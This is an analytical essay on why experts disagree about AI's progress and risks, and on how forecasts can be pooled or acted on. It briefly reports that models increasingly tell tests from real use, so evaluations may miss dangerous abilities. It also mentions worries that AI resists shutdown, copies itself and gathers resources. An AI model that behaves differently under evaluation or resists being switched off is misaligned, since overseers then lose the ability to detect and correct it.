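LEAP's experts are unsure, as they should be if the evidence is thin. Their own uncertainty accounts for about half of the spread in their forecasts. Some prominent researchers are much more confident. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Thin evidence can't justify both figures, so at least one of them must be getting most of his confidence from his prior.

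Convergence depends on new data, which arrive quickly for benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which ruled out the lower forecasts. Experts and superforecasters also moved closer together on AI's overall impact within nine months.

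Forecasts of catastrophe have had no comparable test. The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% through years of rapid progress. The evidence may have been too thin to change it, or researchers may have ignored the evidence.

Data could settle whether AI research will speed itself up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses estimates of r, which must exceed 1 for fully automated research to keep accelerating. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

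The estimates are very uncertain. To improve them, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI. The companies have these figures, so it is mainly outsiders who lack evidence on this question.

### What insiders know

AI companies use new systems themselves before they sell them, so their staff can see changes that outsiders can't. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An outsider forecasting in July without this data would have missed a very large change.

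Anthropic published the number voluntarily. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, point out that current reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. The figures companies volunteer are incomplete and hard to compare.

The gap in information could widen as AI becomes better at research. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees whether companies would release models that can substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Many said a release would help competitors, or that companies would rather use their scarce chips for their own research. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do the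 work of researchers paid $1 million. Others replied that companies need revenue and can't afford to hold back their best product.

Outsiders face a similar problem when a company removes passages from a safety evaluation before publishing it. Suppose a company hides a result 60% of the time if it is alarming and 20% of the time if it is reassuring. A reader who initially saw a 25% chance of an alarming result should raise this to 50% on finding the passage blacked out. An employee who has read the passage knows the result, so the two disagree even though neither has made a mistake. If the company hides such passages equally often whatever the result, perhaps because they would help attackers, the reader should stay at 25%. Most readers don't know which policy the company follows.

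If inside information matters, company staff should forecast differently from outside experts. The heads of AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the median LEAP expert. The evidence that ordinary staff also differ from outside experts is weaker than people often assume. Anthropic's survey found a huge gap between its employees and US adults, but it didn't include outside experts. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, but they interviewed only nine academics and seven current employees of the leading companies.

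In the largest comparison, Murphy and colleagues found no such pattern. They compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. But the groups were fairly small, and many of the industry staff worked outside the leading laboratories, so they may know little more than academics do. The results from Karger and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they mostly combine company staff and policy researchers into one group.

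Disclosure should also narrow the gap, but only if people believe what insiders disclose. Demis Hassabis remarked that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem, and many of LEAP's more optimistic forecasters treated this as strong evidence. The pessimists mostly didn't mention it or dismissed such statements, and one wrote of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Another expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems. Everyone could read Hassabis's remark, but they disagreed about whether to trust it. A figure checked by an independent auditor would have been harder to dismiss.

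### Communities and shared reading

Field's survey of 111 people with experience in AI provides the clearest evidence that opinions cluster. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or AI safety. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew certain technical terms.

Their answers formed two clusters. People in one tended to believe that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, that we can always turn it off if it misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. But the clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with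 both.

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence predicts that advanced AI will resist being switched off, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

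The data support this only weakly. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample contained at most about ten safety researchers, who knew the terms best and worried most. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so a few people from one community may have produced much of the pattern.

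Two other findings count against unfamiliarity as the main cause. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of them, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project had weeks to learn the arguments, and their forecasts hardly changed either.

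Communities worried about AI may also reinforce their own views. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the answers of 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control before 2100 was 25%. Asked when there would be an even chance of AI that can automate over 90% of jobs, half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036. The middle half of AI researchers' answers to a broadly similar question in the 2023 survey spanned more than 70 years.

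One reader said that such agreement can arise when organisers invite people partly because they share certain views, recommend essays by influential members of the group, poll the guests, and report that leaders in the field agree. The organisers replied that guests had voted on which essays to feature, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. However, the guests agreed much less about danger than about dates. Their estimates of the danger ran from 5% to 95%, and a quarter were at or above 50%.

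Sceptics can reinforce one another in the same way. An academic whose colleagues never discuss AI catastrophe will seldom hear the best arguments for expecting it. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, both sceptical and worried participants expected to learn most from whether respected people on their own side changed their minds.

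Forecasters' community seems to matter less for ordinary forecasts about AI's progress. When Murphy and colleagues corrected for the overrepresentation of effective altruists among LEAP's respondents, the results barely changed.

### Money, career and reputation

People on every side accuse their opponents of bad motives. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides those who warn about AI into naive ideologues and opportunists, such as company heads who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to a political ideology rather than to science. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, thinks by contrast that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in mood, and describes himself as "mildly depressed".

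Self-interest is hard to test as an explanation for experts' forecasts because it can explain almost any forecast. A company head who predicts rapid progress may be trying to attract investors. One who warns of disaster may want rules that hurt smaller rivals, and one who says the risks are small may want no rules.

Even people with similar financial interests can disagree. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any individual human by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis thought AGI might take another five to ten years. Someone who believes that money drives forecasts could say that Musk had more investors to impress, and could have found a similar explanation if Hassabis had predicted the earlier date.

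If company staff were mainly advertising their products, they should also predict good results for workers. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the AI experts, about half of whom worked in industry, were more pessimistic than the economists. Assuming rapid progress, they expected US unemployment of 8% in 2050, while the economists expected 6%. They also expected workers to receive 40% of the country's income, while the economists expected 45%. This is only suggestive, because the pessimism may have come from the policy researchers in the group rather than the industry staff.

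The safety leaders' answers don't simply match their career interests either. Many of them work on preventing AI from escaping human control, yet on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on that problem. They wanted more attention given to the danger that a few people use AI to seize power. However, some respondents may have misunderstood the question, and they weren't asked whether their own projects would benefit.

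Sceptics have interests too. A professor who has spent a career on other methods loses standing if today's methods lead to AGI, and a well-known critic of AI hype has a reputation to protect. An economist may suffer more for a wild forecast that proves wrong than for a cautious one that everyone else also got wrong. None of these studies measured such pressures, so explaining sceptics' views this way is as speculative as Andreessen's charge. Open Philanthropy, a funder that has long been concerned about AI risk, helped pay for both LEAP and the economic survey, although the median forecasts in both are much less dramatic than those of people who expect an intelligence explosion.

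A person's stake in the outcome is a reason to give their statement less weight, but not to ignore it. Suppose the head of a company would announce that a breakthrough was close in 80% of cases where it was and 40% of cases where it wasn't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of two, and a listener who thought a close breakthrough was 20% likely should move to 33%. If a researcher with nothing to gain would say the same thing in 50% of cases where it was true and 5% where it wasn't, the ratio is ten, and the same listener should move from 20% to 71%. People who ignored company heads in 2025 made less accurate forecasts than they could have.

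### Misjudging one's own group

If people follow their peers, it matters whether they know what their peers think. Caviola and Saad (2025) tested this in *Futures with Digital Minds*, using another uncertain question about the future. In early 2025, they asked 67 people to estimate how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience will exist by 2040, and to guess the median estimate in their own expert group. More accurate guesses could earn participants more money.

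| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI researchers and policy experts thought their colleagues were much more cautious than they actually were, and this was the only statistically significant error (p = 0.01). The seven forecasters made the opposite mistake, but they were too few to test. All five average guesses lie between 30% and 42%, while the actual medians range from 15% to 50.5%. People seem to have thought their group was closer to the middle than it was.

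Caviola and Saad offer several explanations. The AI experts may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that other people are generally too conservative. They may also have heard few bold forecasts because people feel pressure not to share them. Or the survey may have attracted people who take digital minds unusually seriously, in which case the guesses could have been right about the profession even though they were wrong about the sample.

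If social pressure is the explanation and it also affects forecasts of AI's impact, public debate could make a profession look more cautious than it is. Members would then have a reason to stay quiet or move towards a consensus that doesn't exist. One survey about digital minds can't show that this happens elsewhere.

### Whether to move towards a dissenter

Forecasters also have to decide how to respond to people who disagree with them. Aumann's agreement theorem gives an answer for ideal reasoners with a common prior. Philosophers have asked the same question about fallible people, who can't be sure they reasoned well. Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for someone who is equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence.

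According to the conciliatory view, people should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees with them. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga describes two friends who watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. If asked before the race, each would have said that, in a disagreement, the other was as likely to be right as they were. The disagreement itself gives neither a reason to change that assessment.

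David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Both are usually reliable, so both should become much less confident in their answers. Neither can fairly use their own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake, because the calculation behind it is in dispute.

Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). He accepts that a peer's opinion is evidence but argues that the original evidence still counts. Two people who have both misread that evidence don't become reasonable just by adopting a view halfway between their own.

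Suppose Nadia and Leo have read the same reports and have equally good forecasting records. Nadia sees a 20% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2029, and Leo sees a 60% chance. If they give each other equal weight and take the average, both move to 40%. But suppose the reports, properly read, support 20%. On Kelly's view, both should end up closer to Nadia's figure, perhaps at 30%, because the reports count as evidence alongside the two opinions. He offers no formula for weighing them. His advice is also hard to follow, since Leo believes the reports support 60% and will conclude that Nadia should change her estimate more than he should.

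Now suppose eight more people agree with Leo. If all nine reached 60% independently, equal weight would take Nadia to 56%. If the eight simply copied Leo, she has still met only one dissenting opinion and should stop at 40%. Most real cases fall between these two. If each person's errors are equally large and any two of the dissenters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n dissenters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

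independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine dissenters are worth 1.8, which would take Nadia to about 46%. A hundred would still be worth less than two. This is why it matters whether the safety leaders had read the same essays, and whether superforecasters all start from the same historical averages. Nobody has measured the correlation for either group. It may be lower than it looks, because someone who adopts a colleague's forecast after checking it carefully adds more than someone who copies it.

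People must also decide who counts as a peer. Elga points out that people who disagree about a complicated subject such as abortion usually disagree about many related questions too. So each already thinks the other has poor judgement on the subject, and the equal-weight view doesn't require either to change their mind much. The same is true of AI. A safety researcher may think a superforecaster is wrong about alignment, the speed of progress and the value of theoretical arguments, and the superforecaster may think the same of the researcher.

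Christensen's restaurant case suggests a stricter test: judging the other person on grounds that don't depend on the dispute, such as their record on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, neither the worried nor the unworried participants had the better record, so neither group can use it to dismiss the other.

Even two groups that accepted each other as peers would still have to decide how to calculate the midpoint between their forecasts. The medians in Rosenberg and colleagues' project were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 1.7%, almost six times lower.

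## Ways to reach a consensus and to decide without one

Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups gave forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, and an official who wants one number from them can get it with a calculator. It is much harder to get the people themselves to agree. The usual procedures for turning many views into one differ in how far they even try:

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | Whether people end up agreeing |
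|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Separate forecasts | One probability or range | No, a formula combines them |
| Delphi method | Anonymous forecasts and reasons, over several rounds | Revised forecasts, usually closer together | Partly |
| Negotiated report | Published research and reviewers' comments | A text that contributors can broadly accept | On the wording and some findings |
| AI forecasting system | A question and whatever information the system finds | One probability or range | Only if they choose to trust it |

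### Pooling forecasts

The ordinary average of the two forecasts, about 10%, makes sense for someone who thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20%, or 10.06%. The lower forecast hardly affects this average, which would still be about 10% if the sceptics had put the chance at one in a billion.

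The alternative, 1.7%, comes from the geometric mean of the two odds (the square root of their product). Defenders of this method like that it gives the same result whether the official pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. For example, if something happens that is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not, the two forecasts rise to 1.2% and 71.4%, and the geometric method gives 15% in either order. Ordinary averages give 53% if the official pools first and 36% if the official updates first.

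For someone who believes that one group is right, 53% is the correct answer. The worried group found the evidence less surprising, so the evidence is also a reason to trust that group more. Averaging the updated forecasts with the old equal weights ignores this.

The geometric method has the opposite weakness, because one very confident sceptic can dominate the result. A participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' project put the chance of catastrophe at 0.0000001%. Pooling that with a forecast of 20% gives 0.0016%. A forecast of exactly zero would make the result zero regardless of the other forecasts.

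For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median, which protects against extreme answers. But the median is unstable when a group splits into two camps. In a group of 11 sceptics and 10 worried people, the median is a sceptic's forecast. If two more worried people join, the median becomes a worried person's forecast.

All three methods lose information when people know different things. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of four. Each is now at 80%, so any average is also 80%. But the two pieces together have a ratio of 16, which should take them to 94%. Researchers therefore sometimes move a pooled forecast further from 50%. This is called extremising, and it improved accuracy in Philip Tetlock's geopolitical tournaments. It is riskier for AI because forecasters have mostly read the same evidence, so extremising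 could exaggerate a mistake they share.

#### Why averaged ranges are too wide

Pooling whole ranges can also produce a forecast that is less certain than the forecasters' combined information justifies. For example, two people forecast the total of two dice. One sees only the first die, a 6, and expects a total from 7 to 12. The other sees only the second die, a 2, and expects 3 to 8. Both are perfectly calibrated because their probabilities are correct given what they know. But the average of their two distributions runs from 3 to 12, even though together they have enough information to know that the total is 8.

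This happens whenever calibrated people have different information. Let V be the average variance of their forecasts, and let D be the variance of their central estimates around the group's average. The pooled distribution has a variance of V + D, but the expected squared error of its central estimate is only V − D. For the dice, averaged over all possible rolls, V is 2.92 and D is 1.46, so the pool has a variance of 4.38 when 1.46 would be right. Its standard deviation is 73% too large.

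The extra width can be useful when individual forecasts are too narrow, because it partly corrects their overconfidence. When AI Digest asked people for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it. Metaculus averages distributions for numerical questions, and AI Impacts did the same with researchers' timelines.

### The Delphi method

Unlike pooling, the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, gives experts a chance to change their minds. They answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. This continues for several rounds. Anonymity lets people revise an answer without embarrassment and makes it harder for the most senior person to dominate.

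The Delphi method does narrow the range of experts' opinions. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest first answer was 100 times the lowest. After five rounds, it was little more than twice the lowest. Because no such attack took place, nobody could check whether the final answers were more accurate than the first ones.

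Later researchers tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than pooled individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one, and tied in two. These results favor Delphi, but many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, a very different task from forecasting the effects of superhuman AI.

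Convergence alone is also weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose five experts answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, see that the median is 10%, and all move halfway towards it. Their new answers are 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The spread has halved, but the median is still 10%. To improve the median, someone has to cross it, and they need more reason to do that than a summary of what others think.

Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts, much as in a Delphi exercise, but few revised them by much. This method seems to work best when people disagree because some of them missed a fact. But the sceptics and the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' later project could already list each other's best arguments.

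### Negotiated expert reports

Governments that want an official view usually commission a report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and the national nominees then commented on a full draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

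Some contributors disagree strongly with each other. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", and Tom Davidson, who thinks a shortage of data won't stop an intelligence explosion. Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton were both senior advisers. Contributors didn't have to endorse the result, since under its disclaimer the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any contributor.

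A group like this can agree on a description of its disagreement. Bengio and colleagues write that "economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" on jobs. Some expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, and others expect much lower employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues also call it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, but they don't give probabilities for these outcomes in their summary. A contributor who reads "plausible" as 5% and one who reads it as 60% could both accept that sentence.

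The UN General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, with a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. Its 40 members published their first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. They describe the report as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. They also list questions they can't yet answer with confidence, including whether AI's benefits for individual tasks will add up to faster growth, how the labour market will change, and whether existing AI rules work.

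On the economy, the panel writes that forecasts "span an order of magnitude". That fits the two lower estimates it cites, a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years and a rise in GDP of 5% to 7%. But it then adds a scenario in which output rises tenfold, far outside that span. The panel also misdescribes Karger and colleagues' results by giving 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity growth. Its footnote shows that this is the economists' forecast of productivity growth from all causes. A reader who missed the footnote would think that the typical economist expects AI to add about 17 times as much to productivity growth as Acemoglu does.

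A consensus text can also make a dispute look more settled than it is. The panel contrasts a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But Karger and colleagues describe Danish research that found a similar fall among young workers that was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. If that research is right, Danish and American institutions may not differ much, and AI may not be the main cause in either country.

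The two reports support each other less than they appear to, because they share people and sources. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel that wrote the second, two of the first report's senior advisers sit on that panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the first report. Both reports also use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long.

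#### The climate comparison

Supporters often hope such bodies will do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done for climate change. IPCC reports define "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Government representatives approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the science afterwards.

IPCC authors have much more to work with. Thermometer records cover the world from about 1850, ice cores go back 800,000 years, and every serious climate model starts from the same physics. Even so, agreement took a long time. In 1979 a committee of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC was still giving that range in 2013 and didn't narrow it until 2021, when it put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C.

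The IPCC has had far less success with social effects. In 2022 it found that estimates of the economic damage from warming varied so widely, and came from such different methods, that it couldn't give a robust range. Forecasts of AI's impact resemble those damage estimates more than the temperature forecasts. Experts have no agreed laws, like those of physics, for how firms adopt a technology, and the technology changes while they are writing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured a model that could do tasks that take a person just over three hours 80% of the time.

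Politics adds to the difficulty. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these bodies lose authority if they become too political or too remote from what governments need. The General Assembly has already set one political limit on the UN panel by excluding military AI from its work.

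Sarma and colleagues would rather have experts map their disagreements than reduce them. They want officials to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, and not only that "economists disagree."

### Asking an AI system

AI forecasting systems might make it possible to forecast without relying on any camp of human experts. A typical system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, asks several language models for a forecast and combines their answers. Hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so an equally skilled system would make good forecasts far more widely available.

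On short-range questions, the best systems have nearly caught up with professionals. Metaculus runs contests in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bots' average scores against the professionals were:

| Season | Bot team's score (0 means equal) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
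| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about a quarter of 1% less, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

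Adding too many bots to a team made its forecasts worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer. In the spring, according to Metaculus, the best bot scored −4.51 alone and teams of two to ten scored about −2, but larger teams did worse. Pooling forecasts helps when the members are good and make different mistakes, but most of the extra bots were weaker.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from another benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the statistical adjustment used in the comparison becomes less reliable every month.

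*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this frozen baseline and points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the teamwork that usually improves their results. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus contests largely avoid the problem because both teams answer fresh questions at the same time. Before Metaculus published the close results of 2026, Good Judgment had cited those contests as evidence that people were well ahead.

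Its other objection, that AI models copy market prices, matters more for forecasts of AI's impact because there is no useful market price for an outcome like human extinction by 2100. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see, so it was mostly copying them. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on interest-rate decisions, the system matched the market and relied heavily on market data.

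#### Conditional and long-range questions

Officials mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments restrict the most powerful models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts think AI has since improved but is still behind the best superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test.

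Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead readers about whether a policy works, because governments mostly act when things already look bad. Suppose there is a 20% chance of alarming AI incidents, and governments restrict AI in 80% of the cases where incidents occur and in 10% of the others. If incidents occur, the chance of catastrophe is 15% without restrictions and 10% with them. If no incidents occur, it is 1.5% without restrictions and 1% with them. Restrictions therefore cut the risk by a third in both situations. Yet the correct conditional forecasts are a 7% chance of catastrophe if governments restrict AI and a 2.2% chance if they don't.

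One solution is to forecast each situation separately and change only the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. The institute's researchers test this approach in the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Success in the game would be encouraging but not conclusive, because researchers can't replay real events.

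AI forecasters, like human ones, have done poorly at predicting AI's own progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some of the AI systems' bias may come from how people instruct them. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound advice for most questions about the next few months, but applying it to the long-term impact of AI means assuming an answer to the main dispute, and a worried forecaster would have no reason to accept the result as neutral.

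### Policies that different groups support

People with different forecasts can support the same policy. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers affected by AI, as did majorities of the other groups. There is also some evidence that retraining works. Karger and colleagues cite a study of the US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, which found that the programme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised cumulative earnings by over $18,000. Helping people change jobs is useful whether AI displaces one worker in a hundred or one in ten, unless AI can also do the new jobs.

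Only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee, in which the government offers work to anyone who wants it, compared with 57.1% of the public. More economists, 37.4%, supported universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

Economists were far less willing than the public to support a job guarantee, even though they expected a bigger fall in work if AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or seeking work in 2050, and the median member of the public expected 57.7%. Different forecasts therefore don't explain the gap in support. The two groups probably disagree about what a guarantee would cost, how well it would work or what governments owe people, and a better forecast of AI wouldn't resolve those disagreements.

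### When the forecast matters

Whether a gap between forecasts affects a decision depends on how much the action costs. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $2 trillion, and one person puts its chance at 1% and another at 20%. Two available precautions would each halve the chance, but one costs $5 billion and the other $50 billion.

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $10 billion | $200 billion |
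| Precaution costing $5 billion | Worth it | Worth it |
| Precaution costing $50 billion | Not worth it | Worth it |

A precaution is worth its cost if

p > C / (r × L)

where p is the chance of the disaster, C is the cost of the precaution, r is the share of the risk it removes and L is the loss. The threshold is 0.5% for the cheap precaution, which is below both forecasts, so these two people can stop arguing and buy it. For the expensive one it is 5%, which lies between them.

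Pooling the forecasts doesn't settle how the official should spend the $50 billion, because the answer depends on the formula. The average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, which is high enough to justify the expensive precaution. The geometric mean of the odds gives 4.8%, which is slightly too low.

The example also assumes that both people expect the precaution to work equally well, and they often won't. If the worried person thinks AI is so hard to control that the cheap precaution would remove only 1% of the risk, they would expect a benefit of $4 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. The sceptic would then support a safety measure that the worried person considers a waste of money. "AI 2027" has a similar disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who put more trust in ordinary controls, although both camps support measures such as independent audits.

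Putting a price on human extinction is even harder. A person who considers the loss vastly greater than $2 trillion will find most precautions worthwhile at a 1% risk of extinction. One of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics meant roughly this when asking for the same response to a 1% risk as to a 25% risk.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because an attack is plausible and its consequences would be severe. This approach lets governments start preparing before forecasters agree. But governments can't prepare fully for everything, so they still have to consider probabilities when deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to fund.

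### Waiting for a trigger

A government can also decide now what it will do if a specified event occurs. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

Sceptics and worried people can both support a trigger without either persuading the other, because they expect different things from it. Suppose a trigger would commit the government to the $50 billion precaution. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance of the trigger being met expects a cost of only $500 million. A worried person expects to need the precaution and gets a commitment to it in advance.

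Humanitarian agencies already work this way. The United Nations panel describes programmes that send cash or food when a forecast points to drought or crop failure, before families run out of options. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that people eat better and sell fewer of their possessions as a result. Because droughts recur, agencies can check how often a given warning preceded a bad harvest and adjust the threshold for acting, but there is no record of AI catastrophes that would allow the same check.

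It is also hard to find an event that both sides consider a reason to act. The best shared crux in Rosenberg and colleagues' project was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. Blake, one of the sceptics, would raise his forecast only from 0.20% to 0.22% after such a finding, so he might well want to cancel the precaution as soon as it took effect. Sceptics were more willing to change their minds after actual disasters, but the worried group would expect a precaution taken then to come late.

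The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page raises the same worry, that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. The problem is worse the longer a government takes to respond. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare a rule and wants it in force before AI can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. It should start when AI can do 49-hour tasks if the length doubles every seven months, or 20-hour tasks if it doubles every four. A government that plans for the slower pace and gets the faster one will have its rule ready about five months late.

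Some triggers may also occur without outsiders noticing. A company may use its strongest system internally for months. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but the UN panel points out that the companies set their own thresholds and no outsider checks them against a common standard.

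Setting every trigger early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules made too soon can entrench measures that don't work. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the timing to the kind of harm. A government can wait until it observes job losses, because they show up in employment statistics and a response that comes a year late can still help the people affected. For security, it should act on what AI can do, before anyone uses it to cause harm.

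For the most dangerous abilities, even a lack of reassuring evidence can be a trigger. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies didn't have to agree on how likely an attack was, or wait for one, before adding the safeguards.
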